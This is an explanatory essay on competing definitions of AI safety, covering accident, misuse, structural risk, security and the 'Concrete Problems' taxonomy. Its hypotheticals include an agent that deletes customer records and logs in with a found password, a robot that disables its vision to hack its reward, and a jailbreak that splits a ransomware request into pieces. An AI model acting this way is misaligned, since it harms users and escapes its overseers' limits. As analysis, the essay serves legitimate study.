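# What counts as AI safety: definitions, core concepts and their effect on research and policy

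## The term "AI safety" and the concepts inside it

AI safety is research, engineering and policy work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence (AI) systems. People who use the term agree on little else. Some use it for preventing everyday failures in ordinary machine learning software, while others mean preventing machines more capable than people from ending human life. Many official documents also include deliberate misuse. The meaning can shift even within a single source. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a paper on how to define the field, notes that Wikipedia's article opens with a definition covering "accidents, misuse, or other harmful consequences" and then describes the field as particularly concerned with existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or a permanent loss of control.

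### One wrong prescription

A hypothetical case helps to separate the ideas. A clinic uses an AI assistant to draft prescriptions from doctors' notes. The assistant drafts a prescription for 50 milligrams of a painkiller when the right dose is 5, a hurried doctor signs it, and someone who takes the tablets ends up in intensive care. Several quite different explanations fit these facts.

If a programmer's update to the dosing screen dropped a decimal point and nobody intended the large dose, it was an accident. If a user entered a false medical history to get the large dose because he planned to sell the tablets, it was misuse. If the notes came from a hospital abroad where clerks write 5,0 for 5.0, and the assistant turned the figure into 50 because it had only ever processed records with decimal points, engineers would call this a failure of robustness.

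In another version, the software worked very well, but toward the wrong goal. The developer had trained it to reduce the number of patients who come back complaining of pain, and bigger doses do reduce that number. This is an alignment problem. The case could also be described as a lack of assurance, because nobody had tested the assistant on this drug and the vendor had no basis for claiming it was safe.

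The last version has little to do with the software. A pharmacist had checked every prescription for years and would have caught this one, but the clinic cut her post because its competitors had automated theirs and charged less. Harm that results from this kind of competitive pressure is structural. In *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger (2023) argues that safety is not a purely technical problem, partly because keeping a human in the loop becomes very expensive.

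One story can fit several categories. The comma story is also an accident and a failure of assurance, since a trial with foreign records would have exposed the fault. It may well be structural too, if the pharmacist had already gone. The drug dealer's success is partly a robustness failure, because a more robust system might have flagged his invented history. But these problems need different remedies. More varied training data would fix the comma error, but it would not fix an assistant that gives overdoses even when the records are familiar, because its training rewarded doing so. Bringing back the pharmacist would require a change outside the code.

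Harm, hazard and risk also need separate definitions, because everyday speech uses them interchangeably. Harm is damage to people, property or the environment and, on wider definitions, to rights, institutions and wellbeing. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, such as an assistant with no upper limit on the doses it drafts, and it exists even when nobody gets hurt. Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. The pharmacist lowered the risk without removing the hazard, because the assistant still had no upper limit on doses.

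| Concept | Working definition | A remedy in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Harm from an AI system that nobody intended | A hard limit on doses; a log of near misses |
| Misuse | Harm that a person deliberately brings about with an AI system | Identity checks; prosecution |
| Robustness | Continuing to behave acceptably on unfamiliar or hostile inputs | Foreign records in training; a stop when the input looks odd |
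| Alignment | The match between what a system pursues or does and what some person or group intends or values | A different training objective |
| Assurance | Producing evidence and argument that a system meets a stated safety claim | Trials on each drug before the clinic switches the system on |
| Structural harm | Harm that arises from how AI changes incentives and institutions, with no single failure or culprit | A staffing rule, or a change in how insurers pay clinics |

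These definitions vary between authors. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a history of the field, calls a system aligned if it behaves according to the values of a particular entity, which may be a person, an institution or humanity as a whole. By that definition, an assistant could be aligned with the clinic's owner but bad for the patients. *TASRA* (2023), a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI, includes a type of risk similar to structural harm. It covers cases where no single institution is primarily responsible, while the other five types are distinguished by what a technology's creators intended.

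### From "friendly AI" to "AI safety"

The worry is older than all of these labels. *TASRA* traces it to the fiction of Samuel Butler and Karel Čapek, and then to scientists such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener. In 1960, Wiener attributed the danger to the difficulty of giving a machine a purpose that matches what people actually want.

The first label to gain a following was "friendly AI". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to build safe advanced AI. Burden et al. summarise his idea of a friendly AI as one that, on the whole, acts benevolently and benefits humanity. The institute later stopped trying to hasten advanced AI and turned to its dangers, and in 2012 it renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). During the same years, the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed related arguments at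 Oxford about superintelligence, by which he meant an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field.

In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy proposed safety as an alternative to machine ethics. He argued that attempts to let machines make ethical decisions were misguided and called instead for "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents". When MIRI interviewed him about the argument, which it dated to 2013, he explained that machine ethics aims to build an artificial ethicist that passes judgment on people, possibly on who lives and dies, whereas he wanted machines that are simply safe and law-abiding. He challenged colleagues to build systems that could prove themselves safe even while rewriting themselves into more capable versions. MIRI (2014) likewise discussed safety in connection with artificial general intelligence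 (AGI), meaning a machine that can pursue goals across a very wide range of situations. These early uses of the phrase were therefore about hypothetical future machines, although it sounds like a term for general engineering.

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risks, brought AI researchers, economists and lawyers together in Puerto Rico. It then published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015). The signatories included Yudkowsky and Bostrom but also Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and the founders of DeepMind. The letter's stated goal is "robust and beneficial" AI, and it explains that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". It does not use the phrase "AI safety".

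Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, set out the agenda behind the letter, and it is broad. Their short-term priorities include unemployment, legal liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy. Under computer science they list four areas:

- verification, or proving that a system has certain formal properties ("Did I build the system right?")
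- validity, or making sure that a system which meets its formal requirements does not still behave badly ("Did I build the right system?")
- security against manipulation by outsiders
- control by humans after the system has started to operate

Much later argument depends on the difference between verification and validity. A verification theorem, they write, has the form: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then the behaviour satisfies requirements ψ. The outcome can be bad even if the theorem is correct, because φ may be false in the real world, as when a clinic that expected decimal points receives decimal commas. The requirements ψ may also be wrong, as with the assistant that kept patients from complaining. Their own example is a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible, which can dump its dirt and clean it up again endlessly. No one can verify ψ in the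 same way, because there is no separate formal definition of "beneficial" to check it against.

They then discuss verification, validity, security and control again, this time for future systems that might surpass people at most cognitive tasks. Control now includes designing "corrigible" systems, which do not resist shutdown or correction. They argue that a non-negligible chance of such systems being developed is enough to justify a modest investment in this work, much as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. Because the same headings cover both current and future systems, specialists in software verification and theorists of superintelligence could see their work as part of one research programme.

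The term "AI safety" came into use unevenly during 2015. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice dated 11 January from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), lists "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" among the signatories. It describes Bostrom, Yudkowsky and MIRI's director Luke Muehlhauser as safety researchers, but Stuart Russell, who led the work on the priorities, as a Berkeley AI professor. The label identified a group of people more than a topic. On 15 January Elon Musk announced $10 million for research grants, and Stop Killer Robots reported his explanation that "AI safety is important". By October the Puerto Rico meeting, officially "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", had a web page headed *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). But the organisers' review of the year, *2015* (Conn, 2015), still used the phrase "beneficial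 AI movement".

### Krueger's account

Krueger, a founding research director at the UK government's AI institute, was already in the field when the term "AI safety" was adopted around 2015. In *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, he writes that, in his view, its adoption was an effort to win legitimacy for work on existential risk by broadening it to include things like self-driving cars that do not crash. The broadening worked well enough that people with no interest in extinction began to call themselves AI safety researchers, and others popularised "existential safety" to counter the dilution. This is one participant's account, written roughly a decade later, and it makes separate claims about timing, meaning and motive.

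He is about right on timing, although the phrase already existed and referred to existential risk. Different people began using it in 2015 and 2016, and they used it for different things. Yampolskiy had earlier asked for proofs of safety under self-improvement, but Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, placed failures of narrow, single-purpose systems and failures of general AI under one heading. They rated the narrow failures no more critical than failures in cybersecurity.

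Krueger's own example, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is a little less apt. The paper defined accidents as unintended and harmful behaviour from poor design (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). But in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, the post announcing the paper, Olah (2016) called its problems "minor issues today" and long-term research questions. He wanted to ground a "very hypothetical and speculative" discussion in real machine learning. Self-driving cars are much more prominent in the 2015 research priorities.

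The motive for choosing a wider word is harder to establish, but the documents show that the field had a legitimacy problem, which gave it good reason to choose one. Russell and colleagues complained that critics had called their agenda anti-AI. Baum (2016), who studied catastrophic risks, reported that many people in AI had received the focus on superintelligence poorly. Conn (2016), in *Transcript*, noticed that researchers at the White House symposia that summer often insisted on discussing only short-term issues, then described their own work on control, transparency and bias.

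None of this proves that anyone chose it for that reason, and Dario Amodei, a central figure, gave a different account at the time. In a conversation that Conn hosted, he told Baum that his interest in safety came from the failures of existing systems. He described speech recognisers that did well on clean, unaccented speech and terribly on accents or noise, and the trouble Google had, while he worked there, with a photo classifier that labelled people of colour as gorillas. He found Bostrom and Yudkowsky thought-provoking but wanted to focus, for now, on systems that people were building or soon would build. He described a "middle space" between scattered technical papers and visionary writing about the far future. Apparently, he was not using the near-term failures as cover for anything else. However, people are unlikely to reveal a rhetorical strategy in a public interview, and different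 people may have had different reasons. Some within the community have also discussed strategy openly. *Branding*, a post on terminology, recommends "AGI safety" over "AI alignment" partly because engineers, politicians and military leaders "perk up" at the word safety. That makes Krueger's reading plausible, though it is still only his interpretation.

The term "alignment" was coming into use during the same period. Russell and colleagues wrote in 2015 about the difficulty of aligning powerful systems' values with our own, and MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* presented alignment research as a subfield of AI. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, which he quotes in *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one*, Krueger reported that "AI alignment" had become the more popular and more specific term for technical work on existential risk.

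The term "alignment" then spread too. Krueger's companion post, *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, dates the change to GPT-3, the large language model (LLM) that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 could do many tasks but did not follow instructions, and alignment techniques made such a model into a product. Researchers began using "alignment" for "getting LLMs to do what we want". Krueger thinks this loses the original idea of getting them to *want* to do what we want, since a system may also fail because it lacks the skill. He adds that people now say "aligned" without making clear whether they have evidence for it, which is the assurance problem, or whether they mean following instructions or sharing someone's values. He thinks all these confusions make the situation look better than it is. *Safety without alignment* (2023) also describes confusion between the terms "safety" and "alignment".

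Some academics did adopt the term "existential safety". Burden et al. built their history around it, defining it as preventing AI from posing risks morally comparable to human extinction or worse. This shows that the term is in use but doesn't explain why people coined it. "AI safety" still has both its meanings. Krueger observes that it is again shorthand for existential safety, but *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) points out that the 2025 *International AI Safety Report* includes cyberattacks and disinformation. Krueger also mentions a researcher who told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

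### Why the boundary matters

The definition of AI safety matters in practice because funders attach money to the label. Musk's $10 million went to the Future of Life Institute to distribute. The physicist Max Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, agreed with an IEEE Spectrum interviewer that other institutions and research groups had followed suit. A labour economist studying automation fits the 2015 research priorities, but she would find it much harder to get funding under a definition confined to existential risk. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) attributes much of the field's direction to effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority.

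Publication works similarly. *AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) reports that AI safety had no independent conference at the time, and that its researchers met in workshops and panels at the large AI conferences. Workshop organisers must decide which papers belong. *What Is AI Safety?* observes that normative work challenging the field's assumptions often falls outside the field's remit, so a paper of this kind may be classed as ethics or fit no category.

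The definition of AI safety also affects whom officials consult. Kate Crawford of Microsoft, whom Baum quotes, called superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today", and she was partly contesting whose problems get attention. Suppose a health ministry looks into the clinic's overdose and calls in experts on AI safety. The ministry will hear about training objectives if the term means alignment, and somebody will ask for the test records if it includes assurance. Whether anyone invites the pharmacist depends on whether her missing post counts as an AI safety matter.

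## Definitions by cause: accident, misuse and structural harm

Many people define AI safety by sorting harms by cause and deciding which causes belong to the field. An inspector looking into the clinic's overdose would probably also start by asking who or what caused it. The cause people pick usually determines who has to address the harm.

### Adding structure to accident and misuse

By 2019, people commonly divided the risks of AI into misuse, such as a faked video of a politician, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road and hitting something. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) kept both categories but argued for a third perspective, which it called structural.

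They objected that the terms "accident" and "misuse" both direct attention to the last step in a causal chain, where a person misused the technology or a system misbehaved. Policymakers then concentrate on that step by writing ethical guidelines for engineers, restricting obviously dangerous technology and punishing culprits. But the chain is often much longer, and somebody could have intervened earlier. For example, Europe's railways ran as designed and nobody misused them, but on one well-known and still disputed reading they helped bring about the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise fast and completely or not at all.

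From the misuse and accident perspectives, changing one agent would make the harm much less likely. A malicious person might have other motives or less access, or an engineer might be more careful or competent. Such a change would leave a structural risk roughly the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare structural risk to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

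AI can change the structure around it. If AI made submarines and missiles easier to track, a nuclear power might fear losing its ability to retaliate and so strike first in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing structures also shape AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed someone even though, according to Zwetsloot and Dafoe, it had detected the victim in time. In their account, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive car would look bad beside its competitors and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Commentators had at first blamed the car's vision system.

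The Uber case illustrates the argument vividly but fits the avalanche test badly, because one engineer who insisted on leaving the brake on might have prevented that death. It is plausible, though hard to prove, that another team under the same pressure would have taken some other shortcut. It seems better to treat structure as a kind of cause that many harms share than as a separate category of harm. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later post that builds on the 2019 article, similarly warns that a separate category for harms with especially important structural causes "would have vague boundaries".

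Although its boundaries are vague, the idea of structural harm changes which experts AI safety needs. People focused on misuse look to experts on biotechnology and other fields whose discoveries can be used for good or harm, while those focused on accidents look to machine learning engineers. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also wanted to include social scientists and historians, because many of them study bad outcomes that nobody intended.

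### DeepMind's four risk areas

Dafoe later joined Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and is one of the authors of its safety plan. In that plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, keep misuse and structure but split the old idea of an accident in two:

- Misuse: a user intentionally gets the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent.
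- Misalignment: the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent.
- Mistakes: the system produces a short sequence of outputs that directly cause harm, without knowing that they would have harmful consequences the developer did not intend.
- Structural risks: harm arises from interactions among many people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented it.

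Google DeepMind (2025) called the third area "accidents" in the blog post announcing the plan, so the word now covers only part of what it covered in 2019.

Shah and colleagues give "knowingly" a technical meaning when applied to software. Harm counts as misalignment if the system produced it for an intrinsic reason that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, so it must be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words, as long as researchers could train a probe, a small tool that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. An extrinsic reason lies in the surroundings. In their example, a system tells a normally funny joke about death to a user who is at a funeral. The joke counts as a mistake because nobody had told the system about the funeral.

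This makes misalignment a large category. It includes a lending model that marks down minority applicants and an assistant that praises whatever argument its user likes. The clinic's assistant that learned to give overdoses is a clear case. The decimal comma case is harder to classify, and two competent engineers could disagree about it. It resembles the funeral case in that nobody told the assistant the notes came from abroad. But the comma was in the notes, and the assistant misread it because its training data contained no foreign records. Shah and colleagues list faulty training data among the intrinsic reasons.

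Shah and colleagues use the four areas to group harms that call for similar remedies. They do not present them as a categorisation, because the areas overlap and leave some harms out. The important difference between the areas is whether there is an adversary. A malicious user will look for ways round a defence, and a misaligned system might too, but an AI system that overloads a power line because it has no record that the line needs maintenance will not. If a misaligned system persuaded a criminal to help it steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), Shah and colleagues would apply the remedies for misuse and misalignment together.

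They then set aside two of the four areas, mistakes and structural risks. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, has already made severe harm from human mistakes extremely unlikely, and they expect it to work about as well for AI. They admit that such harm is so unlikely partly because they count only very serious harm as "severe". Addressing structural risks often requires new norms or institutions, which a developer is badly placed to supply. Both decisions are reasonable in a company's technical research plan, but anyone who used the plan as a definition of AI safety would exclude the case of the clinic's pharmacist.

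Shah and colleagues' definitions of misuse and misalignment leave another gap, because both involve harm *against the developer's intent*. If a government builds a system to track down dissidents and the system does so without making a mistake, no user has defied the developer and the system has done what its makers wanted. An earlier definition of malicious use, which Shah and colleagues quote as similar to their own, would cover this case because it includes any organisation that deploys AI to undermine somebody else's security.

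### The International AI Safety Report

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides risks into three categories. Malicious use includes scams, manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Malfunctions include unreliable output and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks include effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own choices. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members to its advisory panel.

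The malfunction category combines problems that DeepMind's researchers separated. It includes both a system that invents a medical fact and one that escapes human control, because neither operated as its developer or user intended. This is simpler for a minister to read but less useful to an engineer, who needs to know whether the system made a mistake or was working around its overseers.

In their glossary, Bengio and colleagues call an AI system safe if it is "unlikely to cause harm, whether through malicious misuse or system malfunctions". This definition covers two of the three categories of risk in their report on AI safety but leaves out the third, systemic risks. This is probably because the glossary treats safety as a property of a single system, and a systemic risk such as falling wages across an economy is not a property of any one system.

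"Systemic" and "structural" risk have slightly different meanings. Bengio and colleagues define systemic risks as those that arise when AI changes people's behaviour, organisations or society. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's idea of structural risk includes both these changes and the competitive pressure on the people who build AI, which Bengio and colleagues treat mainly as an obstacle to managing risk. The European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" in another sense, to mean large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models.

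Sorting harms by cause also does not determine how wide the field is. The first edition of the international report, in 2025, covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. The causes of these harms had not changed by 2026, but that year's edition drops them to concentrate on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. As a result, the biased lending model, which DeepMind's researchers class as misalignment, is outside the report's focus.

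| Question about the harm | Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Shah and colleagues | Bengio and colleagues | Remedies the label favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did a user intend it? | Misuse | Misuse, if the developer did not want it | Malicious use | Limits on access, monitoring, prosecution |
| Did the system act against its developer's intent, for reasons inside it? | Accident | Misalignment | Malfunction | Better training and oversight, containment |
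| Did the system err because it lacked information? | Accident | Mistake | Malfunction | Testing, gradual release |
| Would the risk have remained if any one party had acted differently? | Structure | Structural risk | Systemic risk, if AI's effect on society caused it | Regulation, legal liability, shared norms |

### Safety against security

Engineers in many fields use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attacks. Zhiqiang Lin, Huan Sun and Ness Shroff argue in *AI Safety vs. AI Security* that AI researchers should make the same distinction. They define an AI system as safe if it avoids unintended harmful outcomes despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and as secure if it is resilient to intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

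Sending a message over a noisy line illustrates the difference between accidental and deliberate harm. Alice sends Bob a message *m* with a checksum, S = CRC(*m*), which anyone can calculate from the message. Bob recalculates the checksum, and if it doesn't match, he knows that noise has garbled something. But if Eve deliberately changes the message, she can calculate a new checksum to match, and Bob will notice nothing. To protect against Eve, Alice needs a message authentication code, S = MAC(*m*, *k*), which depends on a secret key *k* that only she and Bob have. Noise and Eve might alter the message in exactly the same way, but Alice needs a different defence against Eve because Eve can respond to the checksum.

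This is a good reason to keep safety and security apart, but it produces different labels from the international report. The Ohio State researchers classify the drug dealer who gave the clinic a false medical history as a security problem, because he deliberately exploited the system. Under Bengio and colleagues' definitions he is a safety problem, since they include malicious misuse in safety and reserve security for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks and leaks.

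Lin, Sun and Shroff's definitions of safety and security also do not clearly cover misuse that requires no attack. If a swindler asks a chatbot for a convincing letter from a bank and the chatbot writes it, he has not tampered with its data, algorithms or operations, so he falls outside their formal definition of AI security. The harm was hardly unintended, so the case does not fit their definition of safety very well either. Their examples of security include deliberate misuse of chatbots for disinformation, which goes beyond their formal definition. They acknowledge that misuse is difficult to place and that the two fields affect each other. For example, if a hacker breaches a car's security and takes it over, the crash that follows is a safety failure.

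"AI security" has no settled meaning. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Security Priorities* that its meaning has shifted dramatically in a decade. Early researchers mostly studied inputs that fool classifiers and attackers who poison training data. The term now also covers protecting model weights, testing whether models help people carry out cyberattacks, using AI for defence, and containing AI agents that may be malicious. Some people extend it to AI's place in national security strategy, and the British government has put "security" in the name of its AI institute.

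Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rank priorities for the field. The experts placed a standard set of terms ninth among the ten most cost-effective priorities but not among the ten most important, so they seem to have seen inconsistent terminology more as cheap to fix than as urgent. Several of the researchers who ran the survey disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services, and a broad definition of the field suits such companies. But including malicious agents raises a real difficulty for any division based on human intent, because an agent can behave like an attacker when no person is attacking anyone.

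### A jailbreak

A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past a model's safeguards. For example, a chatbot might refuse to write a program that locks a hospital's files until the hospital pays a ransom, but write every part of it when the user splits the job into harmless-looking pieces. Bengio and colleagues report that rewording a request or breaking it into smaller steps still sometimes works.

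The man meant to do harm, so this is misuse under all three schemes. It is also a failure of robustness, because the developer had trained the model to refuse such requests and it did not recognise this one when it was split into pieces. It may even count as a malfunction under the international report's glossary, since the system did what its user intended rather than what its developer intended. Lin, Sun and Shroff would call it a security breach that defeated a safety filter.

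Who should act depends on how the case is described. If the problem is misuse, the company should vet its users and the police should find the man. If it is robustness, researchers need to train the model on requests that arrive in pieces. Someone thinking about structure would ask why the company released a model with such weak refusals, and might find that a competitor's launch date influenced the decision. Shah and colleagues would combine training the model to resist jailbreaks, monitoring, restrictions on who can reach dangerous capabilities, and a "red team" of people who try to break the defences before criminals do. A company that files the case under one heading might stop there, for example by banning the man for misuse without fixing the weakness he exploited.

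### An agent that goes too far

AI can also cause harm without a malicious user. For example, a woman with an online shop might ask an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to make her website faster. The agent deletes three years of customer records, and the site speeds up. Then it finds a password in an old file, uses it to log in to the hosting company's server and gives her site more memory. Neither she nor the agent's developer wanted it to do these things.

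Suppose an AI agent deletes the only copies of some records. This is an accident under the 2019 classification and a malfunction under the international report's. In DeepMind's scheme, the category depends on why the agent deleted them. If nobody had told it that these were the only copies, the deletion looks like a mistake, and the remedy might be more testing or a separate check that verifies each action before the agent takes it. If its training had rewarded speed regardless of the consequences, the agent is misaligned. Its developer should then retrain it and treat it as an untrusted insider, with limited permissions and close monitoring.

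Shah and colleagues argue that examining the model is enough to assess misalignment for a given input, whereas assessing the other areas requires looking at the wider setting. That may be true for a developer, but the shop owner and the hosting company can see only that the records are gone and that something used a password without permission. They cannot inspect the model or its training, so they may never learn which label applies.

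The hosting company will treat this as a break-in and call its security staff. It is a safety failure under the Ohio State definitions, because no person intended it. Gekker and colleagues count containing such agents as part of AI security. The company's practical steps are much the same either way, beginning with a password change.

Remedies for one of these cases can make the other worse. An agent that reliably did what its user wanted would have spared the customer records, but it would also have been more useful to the man attacking the hospital. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this argument about future artificial general intelligence in *Misalignment or misuse?*. They think that misaligned systems would pose catastrophic risks, that aligned ones would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of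 misuse. They think techniques that avoid this are possible in principle, and they consider robustness, methods for controlling AI systems and especially good governance essential. Their argument is about systems that do not yet exist, so it cannot show how large the trade-off will be. Still, it means that a researcher who defines safety as alignment could count a new technique as progress while a colleague who includes misuse counts it as a setback.

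### Negligence

Both of these cases were foreseeable. If the chatbot's developer knew that split requests got through and released it anyway, "accident" sounds too mild, yet the company did not misuse anything. Krueger (2023) argues in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* that most existential risk from AI is like this. In his view, calling harm an accident absolves developers who should have known better, and calling it misuse suggests a villain. He says almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but many people will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. He expects reckless and negligent deployment, and regards the large majority of the risk as structural, as with climate change.

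Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later the lead author of DeepMind's plan, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought "structural", rather than "accident", suggested that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Steven Byrnes, another researcher, pointed out that the presidential commission on the accident at the American nuclear plant Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. They seem right about ordinary engineering usage. Krueger called Shah's point a good one, but he worried that people who hear "accident" will think developers only need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

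Krueger later added that he objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and Byrnes agreed on this point. Byrnes imagined a war in which each side's generals tell their AI to win, even if it has to kill people on the other side and bystanders, and the two systems together kill everyone. Neither system did anything its designers had ruled out, and Byrnes did not think either side had necessarily misused its AI. Krueger answered that it would be odd to say the designers had intended human extinction, and suggested that intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications.

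## Definitions by technical problem: specification, robustness and monitoring

Krueger's remark that intentions resemble incomplete specifications would be familiar to engineers. Many researchers who build AI systems define safety by listing the technical problems that must be solved before people can rely on a system, rather than by who or what causes harm. The best-known list appears in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei and colleagues published in 2016.

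### Five problems and a cleaning robot

Amodei and colleagues attribute accidents to poor design, even where the designer had specified the objective only informally. They note that public discussions often call work to reduce this risk "AI safety". They then give three answers to the question of where in the design process things went wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", by Amodei and colleagues, sorts five problems by three causes of harm and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. First, the designer may have written down the wrong objective, so that even a system that learned perfectly from unlimited data would cause harm. Second, the designer may know the right objective, or at least be able to ask a person to judge each case, but judging is too expensive to do often, so the system extrapolates badly from the few cases that somebody checked. Third, the objective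 may be right, but the system may learn badly because the training data were poor or the model was too simple for the task.

| Where the design went wrong | Problem | What the robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong objective | Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is the quickest way across the room |
| Wrong objective | Reward hacking | Disable its own vision so that it finds no mess |
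| Objective too costly to check | Scalable oversight | Throw away a stray phone as if it were a sweet wrapper, because it cannot ask the staff every time |
| Learning | Safe exploration | Put a wet mop in an electrical socket while trying out ways to mop |
| Learning | Distributional shift | Wash an office pet with soap, never having met one in training |

"Concrete" meant that researchers could start experiments at once, but some of the problems, such as avoiding side effects, get difficult quickly. A designer could penalise the robot for breaking the vase, but an office contains too many other breakable things to list. She could instead penalise all change, measured as the distance d(sₜ, s₀) between the office's current and starting states, but the robot would then also resist changes it didn't cause, such as a member of staff moving a chair. A better penalty compares the office with how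 it would look if the robot had stood still, though standing still is not really passive for a robot carrying a heavy box.

Penalising the robot's influence over its surroundings doesn't reliably prevent side effects either. On one standard measure, a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as a single bit of influence, because the robot can only press it or leave it alone. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that to avoid side effects, an agent has to understand the value of everything around it, including things left out of its reward.

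The list is evidence of what Amodei and colleagues wanted people to study, which differed from what people were already studying. They call safe exploration arguably the most studied of the five problems and say that side effects and reward hacking had received very little study. In *Concrete AI safety problems*, OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Christiano and Brockman hoped that the problems would "inspire more people to work on AI safety research".

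### The crashes and the cancer tool

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) object that few people had checked lists like this one against real disasters. They found real cases that seemed to fit three of the five problems and looked at what had gone wrong.

For safe exploration, they chose two crashes of cars that companies were in effect still testing on public roads. One was the 2018 Uber crash, which Zwetsloot and Dafoe had used to illustrate competitive pressure. The car had a human operator, but she was looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and the US National Transportation Safety Board blamed an "inadequate safety culture". The other was a 2016 crash in Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot failed to distinguish the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have overridden the system at any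 time, but he had come to rely on it and was not ready to act. Both cars had safeguards that worked technically, but people failed to use them.

Their example of scalable oversight is a cancer centre in Texas that spent $62 million over five years on a treatment adviser built on IBM's Watson. Privacy law kept the developers from accessing patients' records, so they trained the system on official guidelines and journal articles. Then regulators approved a new drug based on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Doctors revised their lung cancer guidelines, but four cases were too few to change Watson's predictions. The programme closed before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on a patient.

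Raji and Dobbe discuss Netflix as a case of side effects. The company exposed subscribers' viewing records in a contest to improve its recommendations and faced a class action. They also count as side effects harms that occur before a system does anything, such as the poor pay of the people who label its training data. They conclude that work on AI safety concentrates too much on what a developer controls and assumes the designer means well. They want researchers to base their categories on real cases, study ordinary mistakes in construction and maintenance, and give the people affected a say in the safety requirements.

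Some of the cases fit loosely. Amodei and colleagues use "exploration" to mean that a learning agent takes an action of uncertain value to find out what happens. The Uber car was not doing that. One could say that Uber was, by putting the car on a public road, but this makes the company the learner. The Netflix case is mainly about privacy, which Amodei and colleagues called important but set aside. A handful of chosen cases also cannot show how often organisations, rather than models, are to blame.

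The crashes are still evidence against using the list to define AI safety. An engineer who solved all five problems for the Uber car would have had no reason to ask whether anyone watched the operators. Dobbe has since made a similar criticism of the much longer *International AI Safety Report* in his response to it, *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025).

### From three headings to four

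Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind shortened the list in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which presented small simulated worlds for testing agents and sorted the problems in them into two kinds. A specification problem arises when the reward the agent receives differs from what its designers want, and a robustness problem arises when the reward is right but the agent still goes wrong. In 2018 Pedro Ortega, Vishal Maini and colleagues at DeepMind added a third kind, assurance, and many introductions to the field now use all three.

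For CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, specification is about whether a system's behaviour matches its designer's intentions. A robust system "continues to operate within safe limits even in unfamiliar settings", and assurance means that human operators can easily analyse and understand the system. (Safety engineers use "assurance" for something wider, as the next section explains.) CSET says that training operators and fitting a system into existing networks deserve attention but lie outside its account, which therefore leaves out most of what went wrong in the Uber and Tesla crashes.

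The categories also change when people apply them. CSET, which calls AI safety a "fuzzy catch-all", mapped the research literature by searching for robustness, interpretability (the study of a model's inner workings) and reward learning, in which a system learns what its objective should be. It derived these partly from DeepMind's categories of specification, robustness and assurance, but interpretability is only one way of working on assurance, and reward learning is only one way of working on specification.

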